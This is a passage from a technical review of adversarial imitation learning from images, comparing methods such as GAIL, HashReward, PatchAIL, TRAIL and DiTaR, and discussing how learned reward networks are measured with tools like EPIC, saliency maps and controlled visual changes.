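The log-odds reward did best when the expert was a trained program, and $-\log(1-D)$ did best when it was a person. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because the two rewards minimise different distances. People pause, and they finish at different times, so an agent may be unable to match their behaviour exactly. The log-odds distance can penalise such a mismatch without limit, while the distance for $-\log(1-D)$ is bounded.

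They had human data for only two tasks, so the explanation is tentative. But it is a reason to be cautious about Relational Mimic and CNN-AIRL. Both used trained programs as experts, so their rankings of networks may not hold for videos of people.

Human demonstrations also make the true return a less reliable measure. In the door task, some people may have stopped before the door was fully open, although the simulator gives its highest reward only then. Some of the hammer demonstrations had low returns and were probably failures. An agent that imitated these demonstrations perfectly would get a mediocre score. Comparing final scores assumes that the expert was pursuing the same reward that the researchers use for evaluation.

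### Scores on image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

With enough practice, adversarial imitation from images comes close to the expert on many simulated tasks. LAIfO learned 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and mechanisms, with 100 expert episodes and one to three million frames of practice per task. Its average return was about 89% of the expert's. It matched the expert on Walker Walk and scored 618 to the expert's 640 on Walker Run, where behavioural cloning with the expert's actions scored 133. It did much worse with the four-legged figure, reaching 61% of the expert's return for walking and 54% for running.

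The same method looks far worse when agents get little practice. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, Liu, Li and Zhao (2025) gave every agent only 100,000 steps in each environment. They used eight tasks from the Control Suite and 16 from Procgen, a collection of video games whose levels and visual styles change between episodes. The scores below are fractions of the expert's return.

| Method | Source of guidance | Control Suite | Procgen |
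|---|---|---|---|
| LAIfO | Videos, through a learned reward | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| BCO | Videos, through inferred actions | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| BCV-LR | Videos, through inferred actions | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DrQ-v2 (Control Suite) or PPO (Procgen) | True reward | 0.34 | 0.22 |

BCV-LR, Liu and colleagues' method, has no reward network. It first learns from the videos a compact code for what changes from one frame to the next. The agent then learns through its own practice which real action corresponds to each code, and clones the expert's inferred actions. As the agent improves, it collects data closer to the expert's behaviour, which makes the next round of inference more accurate.

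When practice must be limited, BCV-LR currently gives a strong reason to infer actions instead of learning a reward. The method still suffers from compounding error, and Liu and colleagues expect difficulty with tasks such as complex robot locomotion. They propose combining it with a learned reward.

LAIfO's low scores do not show that its reward was wrong. On Procgen, PPO did no better even though it had the true reward. On Finger Spin, in which a robot finger spins an object, LAIfO scored 108 points after 100,000 steps, against 981 for the expert. In its original test, it scored 926 after a million frames, against 932 for the expert. The two tests used different experts, but the contrast suggests that much of the shortfall came from too little training.

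The highest recent scores for rewards learned from video come from methods that do not use a discriminator. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiTaR, which trains on videos of many tasks to predict how the task-relevant part of a scene will change, given the recent frames and a written instruction. The agent receives a positive reward when the observed changes fit the predictions better than they did a moment earlier.

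The tests covered 12 tasks from Meta-World and four from ManiSkill, two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. Every agent received the benchmark's own sparse reward and an exploration bonus. One group received only these, as a baseline for measuring what each learned reward added.

| Learned reward | Success on Meta-World | Success on ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
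| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

DiTaR added 37.5 points to the first row's score on Meta-World and 12.9 on ManiSkill. Diffusion Reward and VIPER, which score how likely or predictable the agent's video is, made the agents worse on both benchmarks. ReWiND, which estimates progress through the task, helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Without the first row, a 55% success rate on ManiSkill might have been mistaken for evidence that the learned reward worked. The comparison did not include an adversarial reward, and DiTaR trained on far more varied videos than the other methods.

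*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also uses no discriminator. Its network predicts how far apart two frames of an expert video are, as a fraction of the video's length, and the value is negative if the frames are in reverse order. The reward for a step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it. With 100 videos per task and a success signal, agents learned nine of ten Meta-World tasks almost perfectly within 200,000 interactions.

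These agents also did better than agents trained on Meta-World's own detailed reward, which engineers had written by hand. The final score measures how well agents learn from a reward, and they can learn well from one that doesn't closely match the reward used for evaluation.

Adversarial rewards remain competitive when the rest of the system suits them. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained physical robot arms from 64 × 64-pixel images. Their method, MPAIL2, learns a model of how the scene responds to actions and uses it to plan. Its discriminator-like reward network scores pairs of successive encodings. After less than 40 minutes of training, the robot picked up and placed an object with 82% success, compared with 12% for behavioural cloning.

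The same experiments show that a final score can depend heavily on parts other than the reward network. On a block-pushing task, the full method reached 100%, the version without the planner reached 64%, and the version without the planner or the model reached 0%, although all three learned their reward adversarially. A reinforcement learning baseline also failed every trial, even though it received the expert's actions and, where one was available, a hand-written reward, so judging by final score alone would make that reward seem worthless.

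When Han and colleagues let the reward and value networks help train the encoder, the encodings collapsed in four of five runs. During a collapse, the reward network could no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own data, and the number of successes fell by more than half.

The 100% and 82% come from the best version of the agent saved during training. The last versions reached 62% and 68%. Choosing the best version requires counting each version's successes, which might not be possible in a real application without a true reward. Han and colleagues report both sets of results and acknowledge that they have no practical rule for when to stop training. Orsini and colleagues likewise used the true return to choose their settings. Scores from tuned systems therefore tend to overstate what a learned reward achieves when nobody can measure success.

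### When the score and the ranking disagree

An agent can score poorly even when its learned reward ranks some things correctly. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on Klask, a table-top game in which players hit a ball with pegs. Its agents learned with GAIL from exact states and actions. They played badly even though the discriminator's accuracy was between 55% and 60%, close to the 50% that successful imitation would produce.

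The researchers then took recorded expert states, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and computed the discriminator's logit for each distance. The logit fell with every increase in distance. The reward used to train the expert also included a term for closeness to the ball.

Two things may explain why this did not help the agents. First, the logits covered only a narrow range, so moving closer to the ball earned little extra reward. Second, the expert moved the peg at up to 0.2 metres per second and the agent at up to 1.0, and the discriminator may have relied on this difference.

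The opposite case, where an agent scores well even though its reward ranks behaviour badly, is harder to detect. An agent's return depends on the rewards it received for what it tried during training. Late in training, Relational Mimic's discriminator compares the expert only with an agent that already walks fairly well, so the discriminator's outputs for much worse behaviour have little effect on the final return.

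Suppose one learned reward ranks fast walking first, slow walking second and standing still last, while another also ranks fast walking first but puts standing still above slow walking. Agents trained on either reward could learn the same fast walk and earn the same final score.

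## Direct measurements of the learned reward

Learned rewards can differ in ways that do not affect the agent's final score. To detect these differences, researchers have to examine the values a reward network assigns to particular behaviour. In a simulator, they can compare these values with the true reward. They can also test which parts of the image the values depend on without knowing the true reward.

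### HashReward's binary codes

Cai and colleagues, who proved the error bound for discriminators on compressed images, also built such a discriminator and plotted its reward beside the true reward. Their method, HashReward, encodes each stack of frames $s$ as a short code $b(s)$ with entries close to −1 or 1. The discriminator receives this code instead of the pixels, along with the agent's action. Another network is trained to reconstruct the frames from the code.

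The encoder learns from pairs of inputs, each with a label $y$ that is 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent. For a pair $s_i$ and $s_j$ the loss is

$$L_H=\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}\Big(\lVert s_k-s'_k\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert 1-|b(s_k)|\,\rVert^2\Big)+\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,d_{ij} & \text{if } y_i=y_j\\[2pt] \tfrac12\max(2l-d_{ij},\,0) & \text{if } y_i\neq y_j\end{cases}$$

where $s'_k$ is the redrawn input, $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the two codes, $l$ is the number of entries in a code and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The redrawing error keeps information about the image in the code, and the term with $\lambda$ pushes the entries towards −1 and 1. The last term pulls codes from the same source together and pushes codes from different sources apart. Each entry in which two codes differ adds 4 to $d_{ij}$. With 64 entries the threshold $2l$ is 128, so the push stops once the codes differ in 32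 places.

Changing a few pixels rarely flips an entry, so two nearly identical inputs tend to get the same code. If the action is also the same, the discriminator must give both the same score, which makes it harder for it to memorise individual expert frames. The labels prevent the encoder from discarding whatever separates the expert from the agent. But the loss contains nothing about the task, so the code can also preserve a spurious feature.

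Cai and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with 20 expert episodes per game and 10 million steps of practice. The table gives the scores for five of the games.

| Game | GAIL | HashReward without the binary term | HashReward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 27 | 209 | 220 | 470 |
| Boxing | 27 | −1 | 85 | 96 |
| Breakout | 10 | 32 | 68 | 144 |
| Pong | −18 | −18 | −5 | 21 |
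| Qbert | 3,634 | 4,001 | 4,554 | 4,750 |

HashReward scored highest of nine imitation methods on 12 of the 15 games. The binary term was decisive on Boxing but made almost no difference on Enduro. The labels also mattered, since a version of GAIL that learned binary codes without them scored about zero on both games.

On Pong, only HashReward's agent copied the expert's winning shot, which uses the short side of the paddle. It still lost by an average of about five points.

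The results were weaker on five simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy received exact body measurements, and only the reward network received images. It received one frame at a time, so it had to infer motion from the body's posture and the action. HashReward came first on three tasks, but on HalfCheetah, a running task, the highest score of any method was its −79, compared with the expert's 1,189. On Reacher it did worse than GAIL.

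### Reward curves on Qbert

The most direct evidence about HashReward's learned reward is a plot from one training run on the game Qbert. The true reward rose during training under both methods, but the average learned reward rose with it only under HashReward and stayed flat under GAIL. Cai and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator had become too good at telling the expert's behavior from the agent's to give meaningful rewards. They report similar patterns on the other games.

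However, GAIL's agents reached 77% of the expert's score on Qbert using only the learned reward. Cai and colleagues rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so agents earned more by surviving longer. This incentive alone does not explain the score, because the version with unlabelled binary codes had it too and scored only 360. GAIL's flat reward must therefore have contained useful information about how to play.

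The average reward can stay flat while the agent improves, because algorithms like PPO learn from differences between the rewards in a batch, and the average has no effect. Suppose clumsy hops earn 0.1 and better ones 0.3, and the agent makes equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.2. The agent learns to make the better hops. The discriminator then retrains on the new behaviour, after which those hops earn 0.1 and still better ones earn 0.3. If the agent again makes equal numbers of each, the average is still 0.2, although the agent has improved and the rewards still favour further improvement.

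The flat curve does support part of the diagnosis. For the best possible discriminator, the average of GAIL's usual reward over the agent's own steps is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D^*)\big]=\log 2-\mathrm{KL}\Big(\rho_\pi\,\Big\Vert\,\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)\Big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This average is 0 when the agent and the expert never visit the same states, and it climbs to 0.69 as their behaviour becomes identical. If it stays low while the agent approaches the expert's score, either the agent plays well in a visibly different way or the discriminator has memorised its samples. Both are compatible with a reward that still guides training.

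HashReward's rising curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each point comes from a different version of the discriminator, applied to different behaviour. By the formula above, an ideal curve measures how closely the agent resembles the expert, which usually increases with the score if the expert is good. The curve therefore can't show whether the discriminator rewards playing well or sharing the expert's habits.

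### Reward curves without images

A more recent comparison uses joint angles and velocities as input. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first learns an encoding of these states from 10,000 random steps, without using actions or rewards. The encoding is meant to place two states close together when the agent can easily get from one to the other. The method, LWAIL, then freezes the encoding and trains a discriminator on pairs of successive encoded states. A sigmoid maps the discriminator's output to a reward between 0 and 1.

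Yang and colleagues plotted the total learned reward of a test episode beside its true return, in single training runs on four simulated bodies. They report that the two were positively correlated and that the learned reward was more stable with both the encoding and the sigmoid. Without the encoding, the learned reward fluctuated on HalfCheetah, dropped suddenly on Walker2d and Ant, and followed the true return less closely on Ant.

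Part of the correlation may come from episode length. The sigmoid makes the learned reward positive at every step, and the true reward on Hopper and Walker2d includes a bonus for staying upright. Both totals would therefore tend to grow with episode length even if the discriminator gave every step the same score. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so that curve is better evidence that the learned reward tracks the true reward.

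On HalfCheetah, the less stable reward did little harm. Agents trained without the encoding scored 86 and those trained with it scored 90, compared with 88 for the expert's demonstration. On Ant, adding the encoding raised the score from 41 to 91. An unstable reward curve is thus a poor predictor of failure, which agrees with GAIL's result on Qbert. Yang and colleagues leave tests on images to future work.

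### Scoring the same behaviour with both rewards

Training curves mix changes in the agent's behaviour with changes in the reward network. A proper comparison requires freezing one copy of the network, collecting a fixed set of behaviour, and scoring all of it with both the learned and the true reward. The set should include falls, clumsy walking, expert walking, and behaviour that neither the expert nor the agent showed.

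Two of the experiments above come close to measuring the learned reward directly. Cai and colleagues fed one trained HashReward network 100 frames each from the expert and from Qbert agents with no training, 1 million steps and 10 million steps. The codes for the first two agents differed clearly from the expert's, while those for the third were similar. But the experiment compared codes rather than rewards, and the only behaviour it covered, apart from the expert's, came from the agent's own training. Yang and colleagues mapped LWAIL's reward at every position in a small maze for an agent standing still, and found that the encoding made the map reflect more accurately how the agent can move around the walls.

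Even with a fixed set, subtracting one reward from the other is misleading. A learned reward may be ten times larger than the true one, or differ from it by a constant or by potential shaping, and still lead to the same best policy. Correlating episode totals removes the effects of scale and constants, but not always the effect of shaping. Shaping changes each total by an amount that depends on the starting state, which can weaken the correlation when episodes start in different states.

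Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward $R$ with a corrected version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. If $R$ includes shaping, the potential of $s'$ enters once with a plus sign, through $R(s,a,s')$, and once with a minus sign, through $\gamma R(s',A,S')$. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes what remains. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a set of test transitions and converts it into a distance:

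$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that scaling, shifting and shaping a reward leave both this distance and the best policy unchanged.

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to a maze in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. The reward networks received exact positions. The test transitions came from random behaviour, an expert, or a mixture of the two. The table also gives the true return (higher is better) of the agent that learned alongside each AIRL reward and of a new agent trained on each finished reward.

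| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | Return of the original agent | Return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 |
| Network fitted to the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 |
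| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 |

The AIRL reward with actions has a distance above 0.71 in every column, so it was negatively correlated with the true reward even after the correction for shaping. But the agent that learned alongside it did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. This is the clearest measured case of a learned reward that tracks the true one in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions its own agent made, but not on those of an agent starting from scratch.

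Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make such measurements misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so the measured distance between the two rewards is tiny on data from either, but an agent trained on Mirage does badly. The difference shows up only on data from the mixture, which gets around the wall and then strays.

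Mirage also shows the limits of the guarantee that comes with EPIC. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the true return it loses is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward on the test transitions. $K$ is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes some transition more often than the test set contains it. For a true reward of roughly constant size, two policies can never differ by more than $2\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below $1/(8K)$. $K$ is at least 1, and it becomes enormous if the learned reward attracts the agent to a place the test set hardly covers. A small error on familiar behaviour therefore does not guarantee a good agent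 after training.

EPIC is harder to apply to video because its correction pairs states at random, so a walker can be upright in one frame stack and on its back in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this random pairing evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

A reward that depends only on the newest stack, like Relational Mimic's, avoids this because the correction then only subtracts a constant. For the same reason, however, EPIC can no longer remove shaping within a stack. If the learned reward contains $\gamma c(x_2)-c(x_1)$ for the last two frames, this term cancels over a real video just as ordinary shaping does, but EPIC counts it as a real difference, which can make the distance too large.

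EPIC also needs a true reward to compare with. When none is available, Gleave and colleagues propose comparing several learned rewards with one another, reasoning that a larger cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Agreement between discriminators trained on the same videos is weak evidence, since all of them could depend on the same spurious feature.

### PatchAIL's local scores

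When no true reward exists, researchers can inspect the image instead. *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchAIL, a method whose discriminator makes this easier by scoring each small region of the image separately.

The discriminator consists of four convolutions with 4×4 filters and has no dense layer. The first has a stride of 2 and the others a stride of 1, so the width of the map goes from 84 to 42, 41, 40 and 39. The output is a grid of 39×39 = 1,521 probabilities, each based on a patch of 22×22 pixels. Neighbouring patches are 2 pixels apart, so each pixel that isn't near an edge influences 121 of the probabilities.

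Every patch of an expert image has the label 1 and every patch of an agent image has the label 0, including patches of empty floor. If a floor patch looks the same and appears equally often in both sources, the best output for it is 0.5. PatchAIL uses the log-odds as its reward, so that patch contributes zero, while a patch showing a foot in a position typical of the expert contributes a positive amount.

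By default, PatchAIL averages the patch rewards to give the agent a single reward. Liu and colleagues compared alternatives on two tasks. Agents also learned with the median and the minimum, but tended to fail with the maximum. With the maximum, one patch that looks like the expert's is enough for a high reward, even if the agent is falling over.

Averaging discards information about where the high scores are. Two variants of the method restore some of this information by turning the grid of scores into a probability distribution and comparing that distribution with the expert's average grid. The similarity is $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 1 when the two distributions match. One variant multiplies the reward by this similarity and the other adds it as a bonus. The variants made training steadier on some tasks, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the patches.

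The experiment compared PatchAIL with two discriminators that give one score to the whole image. One learned its own image encoder, and the other shared the encoder of the agent's value network. Each agent had ten expert videos and a million steps of practice. The PatchAIL scores below are for the variant with the bonus.

| Task | Whole image, own encoder | Whole image, shared encoder | PatchAIL | Expert |
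|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 367 | 844 | 833 | 859 |
| Cheetah Run | 791 | 646 | 691 | 890 |
| Finger Spin | 110 | 826 | 943 | 976 |
| Hopper Stand | 762 | 676 | 803 | 939 |
| Walker Stand | 824 | 886 | 972 | 970 |
| Walker Walk | 945 | 952 | 960 | 961 |
| Quadruped Run | 354 | 331 | 416 | 547 |

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 131% over the discriminator with a separate encoder and 11% over the one with the shared encoder. The 131% comes almost entirely from Finger Spin and Cartpole Swingup, and the average gain on the other five tasks is about 6%. On those two tasks, the agents trained with the separate encoder scored much higher halfway through training (547 and 693) than at the end. Patches therefore helped in this experiment mainly by preventing a collapse in performance.

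Patch size also mattered. Scores for single pixels did not produce a good policy. With patches 50 pixels wide, learning was fast at first but could become extremely unstable.

### Heat maps of limbs and joints

Each score belongs to a place in the image, so Liu and colleagues could colour the image by reward, red for high and blue for low. On seven tasks, the colours lined up with moving parts such as a foot or a leaning body, both in the expert's frames and in those of a random policy. Liu and colleagues weighted the patch rewards by a map of where the network's internal features were strongest, which fades out regions where the network responds weakly, so the colours do not show the patch rewards alone.

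They also used these feature maps to compare the three discriminators. On Finger Spin, both whole-image discriminators responded mainly to the finger on the left. On Cheetah Run, Cartpole Swingup and Quadruped Run, the one with its own encoder responded more to the background than PatchAIL did. That whole-image discriminator still trained the best agent on Cheetah Run, so a map that looks wrong to a person does not necessarily mean that the reward trains badly.

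Liu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a technique for highlighting influential image regions, to all three discriminators. They found the results mostly hard to interpret and doubted that the technique suited this kind of reward. They could conclude only that PatchAIL and the shared encoder focused more on the robot and less on the background.

By contrast, *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* uses Grad-CAM to support its own method, CAIL. CAIL trains the discriminator's encoder with additional losses that compare frames. It makes two randomly shifted copies of each agent frame and gives one copy, with encoding $z$, the loss

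$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $z^+$ is the encoding of the other copy, the sum covers the other frames in the batch, sim is the cosine of the angle between two encodings, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the two copies have similar encodings that differ from those of the other frames. A related loss makes the encodings of the expert's frames more similar to each other.

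CAIL treats each agent frame as partly expert, with a weight that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 during training, because a skilled agent's frames should not count as the opposite of the expert's. After 500,000 steps, this adjustment raised the average score on each of the nine test tasks, for example from 460 to 642 on Finger Spin, though scores varied widely between runs.

After a million steps, CAIL's Grad-CAM maps cover the body's joints more completely than those of PCIL, its closest competitor. The paper gives this as a reason for CAIL's better performance, but at that point PCIL scored higher on Walker Walk (952 to 938) and Quadruped Run (427 to 382). The paper compares the maps only visually and does not measure whether better coverage correlates with a better reward.

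Even a map that highlighted a limb perfectly would not show which property of the limb the network rewards. Suppose one network's reward is the forward speed $v$ of a leg and another's is $-v$. The gradients of the two rewards have the same size at every pixel, so a map of those sizes is identical for both, although one reward trains a walker to go forwards and the other backwards. PatchAIL's colours distinguish high rewards from low ones, but only in the frames displayed, and they don't show whether a foot is red because of its speed, its angle or its shade of grey.

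Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the explanations people derive from saliency maps of Atari-playing agents are often impossible to falsify. They find the maps more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Testing a hypothesis by changing the image

A researcher can test a hypothesis about a learned reward by editing the input and checking whether the reward changes as predicted. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this with networks trained by regression to predict the true reward. Those networks had a better training signal than any discriminator, which learns only from the labels "expert" and "agent".

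One network learned from a small grid world where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. The agent earned a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The network received images from before and after each move. Because the agent hides the goal when it arrives, the network would need the earlier image to know where the goal had been and apply the true rule. But a gradient map showed that the network's output depended mainly on the later image.

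Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 1 if no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. They drew images to test this. With the goal deleted, the output was close to 1 but should have been 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 but should have been 1. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the world with a goal in each corner. There the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal still earned the highest reward. The shortcut would fail badly if the world contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object instead.

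A walking video can be edited in the same ways. Playing it backwards, slowing the gait or shifting one leg out of step would show whether a score for the legs depends on how they move. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), which explains a reward through altered trajectories, describes Michaud and colleagues' study as the closest to its own work.

Michaud and colleagues also examined networks for two Atari games by blurring one region of the screen at a time. In Breakout, the predicted reward depended most on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended most on the score display. The Seaquest display changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could detect a point from the changing digits alone. The Breakout display changes one step too late to be useful.

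Removing the display left the Breakout network's output unchanged but made the Seaquest network's output much noisier. Agents trained on the noisier reward still performed reasonably well. With the display, agents trained on the Seaquest network's reward reached 41% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Without it, they reached 58%, although both groups scored lower in absolute terms. The blur map correctly showed what the reward depended on, but not how much removing it would affect the agents.

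Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display from any Atari test of reward learning. This matters for HashReward's Qbert curve because Cai and colleagues used raw pixels as input and mention no masking of the score. An expert's frames would more often show a high score, so a discriminator could learn to favour large numbers on the display. Its reward would then follow the true score even if the discriminator ignored how the character moves. Repeating the run with the digits blanked out would test this explanation.

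## Experiments that add irrelevant visual differences

To find out whether a spurious feature harms the agent, researchers have to add one before training. They change something irrelevant to the task, keep everything else the same and compare the agents' true returns. Editing an image after training can show what the reward network responds to, but not whether that response harms the agent.

The most thorough experiments of this kind come from DeepMind. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found that two irrelevant blocks on a table can be enough to make GAIL fail. Their method, TRAIL, largely avoids the problem.

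### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

Suppose an image has a feature $c$ that matters for the task, such as the height of a block, and a spurious feature $s$, such as the colour of the robot's gripper. If the two vary independently, the logit of the best possible discriminator is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\rho_E(c,s)}{\rho_\pi(c,s)}=\log\frac{\rho_E(c)}{\rho_\pi(c)}+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

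Early in training the agent never lifts the block, so height alone separates the expert's frames from the agent's. As the agent learns to lift the block as often as the expert, the height term shrinks towards zero. The colour term stays the same because the agent can't change its gripper's colour. Any accuracy the discriminator still has then comes from colour. Żołna and colleagues point out that an image generator faces this difficulty less, since it controls every pixel the discriminator receives.

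The effect of the colour term depends on the reward. If every agent frame shows the same gripper, the term adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the best policy when the reward is the log-odds and episodes have equal length. Żołna and colleagues instead used the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which flattens out when the logit is very negative. For example, two agent frames with logits of −1 and 1 earn 0.31 and 1.31. If the gripper colour lowers both logits by 6, the rewards become 0.0009 and 0.0067, and the difference between them falls from 1 to less than 0.006. The discriminator also learns about the blocks more slowly, because it already classifies almost every frame correctly and can reduce its loss only slightly by using them.

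### Two extra blocks

The experiments used two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer. For each task, people steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 100 demonstrations. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, and an evaluation episode lasted 200 steps, so the maximum return was 200. The discriminator received single frames without actions. Żołna and colleagues kept the networks and the policy algorithm the same throughout and compared three main versions:

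- plain GAIL;
- GAIL with early stopping, which cuts an agent's episode short once it appears to be succeeding;
- TRAIL, which adds to early stopping a constraint on what the discriminator may learn.

In the basic task, the Sawyer arm lifts a red block. The harder version adds a blue block and a green block for both the expert and the agent. The table shows the best average return in the first 12 hours of training, with and without data augmentation.

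| Method | Lift, with augmentation | Lift, without | Extra blocks, with augmentation | Extra blocks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 | about 30 | about 5 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 | about 180 | about 10 |

With augmentation, GAIL and TRAIL did about equally well on the basic task. The extra blocks reduced GAIL's return by more than 80% but did not reduce TRAIL's. Behavioural cloning scored about the same with and without the blocks, so the task itself had not become much harder.

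The extra blocks do not differ consistently between expert and agent, but there are only 100 demonstrations, and each starts with its own arrangement of blocks. Żołna and colleagues concluded that the discriminator had memorised the 100 starting layouts and labelled everything else "agent". In the basic task, the discriminator can likewise memorise the red block's starting positions. This probably did less harm because a single block's position is more likely to recur by chance in the agent's own episodes.

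Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the agent's training episodes started from layouts in the demonstrations, so a layout no longer revealed whether a frame came from a demonstration or from the agent. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though its evaluation episodes still started from ordinary layouts. This is strong evidence that the layout information had been hurting performance, because nothing else changed.

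In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations that they did not use for training. GAIL's discriminator gave outputs near 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on and below 0.5 for the new ones, so it misclassified the new ones as the agent's behaviour. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar outputs for both sets throughout training.

### A darker gripper and a useless reward

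The extra blocks can lead a discriminator to memorise, while a change in the gripper's colour distinguishes the expert from the agent in every frame. When Żołna and colleagues gave the expert's gripper a different shade from the agent's, GAIL with early stopping did worse at lifting, even though augmentation randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation. TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrators. The colour change imitates a common problem with real robots, whose appearance changes through scratches and wear after the demonstrations are recorded.

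With both the new gripper and the extra blocks, GAIL made no progress. TRAIL still overtook behavioural cloning, but it took longer than before.

To find out how bad a reward could get, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. A discriminator that had fully exploited a spurious feature would give nearly the same reward. On the basic lifting task, agents trained with this rule still reached roughly half of TRAIL's return. With the extra blocks, their average return was below 5.

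The agent could still learn when everything it did earned a reward of zero, because the policy algorithm also replayed the expert's demonstrations, in which every step earned 1. The agent could therefore expect more reward from actions that led to states like the expert's. This means a moderate score on the basic task doesn't prove that a discriminator recognises lifting. Similarly, the fixed discriminator on Hopper produced a passable hopper without any demonstrations. GAIL's return of about 30 with the extra blocks is low but well above 5, so its reward probably still contained some information about the task.

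### Training the discriminator to forget

TRAIL needs two sets of frames, one from the expert and one from the agent, that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues call these constraining sets. By default, they are the first 10 frames of each episode, when the arm has hardly moved. These frames show the gripper's colour and the layout of the blocks but almost nothing about how well the expert or agent performs the task.

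Let $G(s_E,s_A)$ be the usual GAIL objective for a batch, the sum of $\log D$ over its expert frames and $\log(1-D)$ over its agent frames. If $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ are batches from the constraining sets, TRAIL's discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

The bracket is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining frames correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose it outputs 0.8 for an early expert frame and 0.3 for an early agent frame. Both classifications are correct, so the extra term is active. Here $G$ is $\log 0.8+\log 0.7=-0.58$, and subtracting it adds 0.58 to the objective. If both outputs were 0.5, the term would add 1.39, so training pushes the discriminator to stop telling the two frames apart. The term switches off once the discriminator gets more than half of the early frames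 wrong, which keeps the discriminator from learning to reverse the labels.

The gripper has the same colour in the fifth frame as in the last, so a network that can't use colour early in an episode is less likely to use it later. But the loss still allows a network to ignore colour until the arm holds a block and use it from then on.

Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on the two tasks tested, and performance gradually declined with more, presumably because later frames show the task under way. Frames from a random policy run in both the expert's and the agent's settings worked about as well, but collecting them requires access to the expert's setup, which a researcher with only the videos doesn't have.

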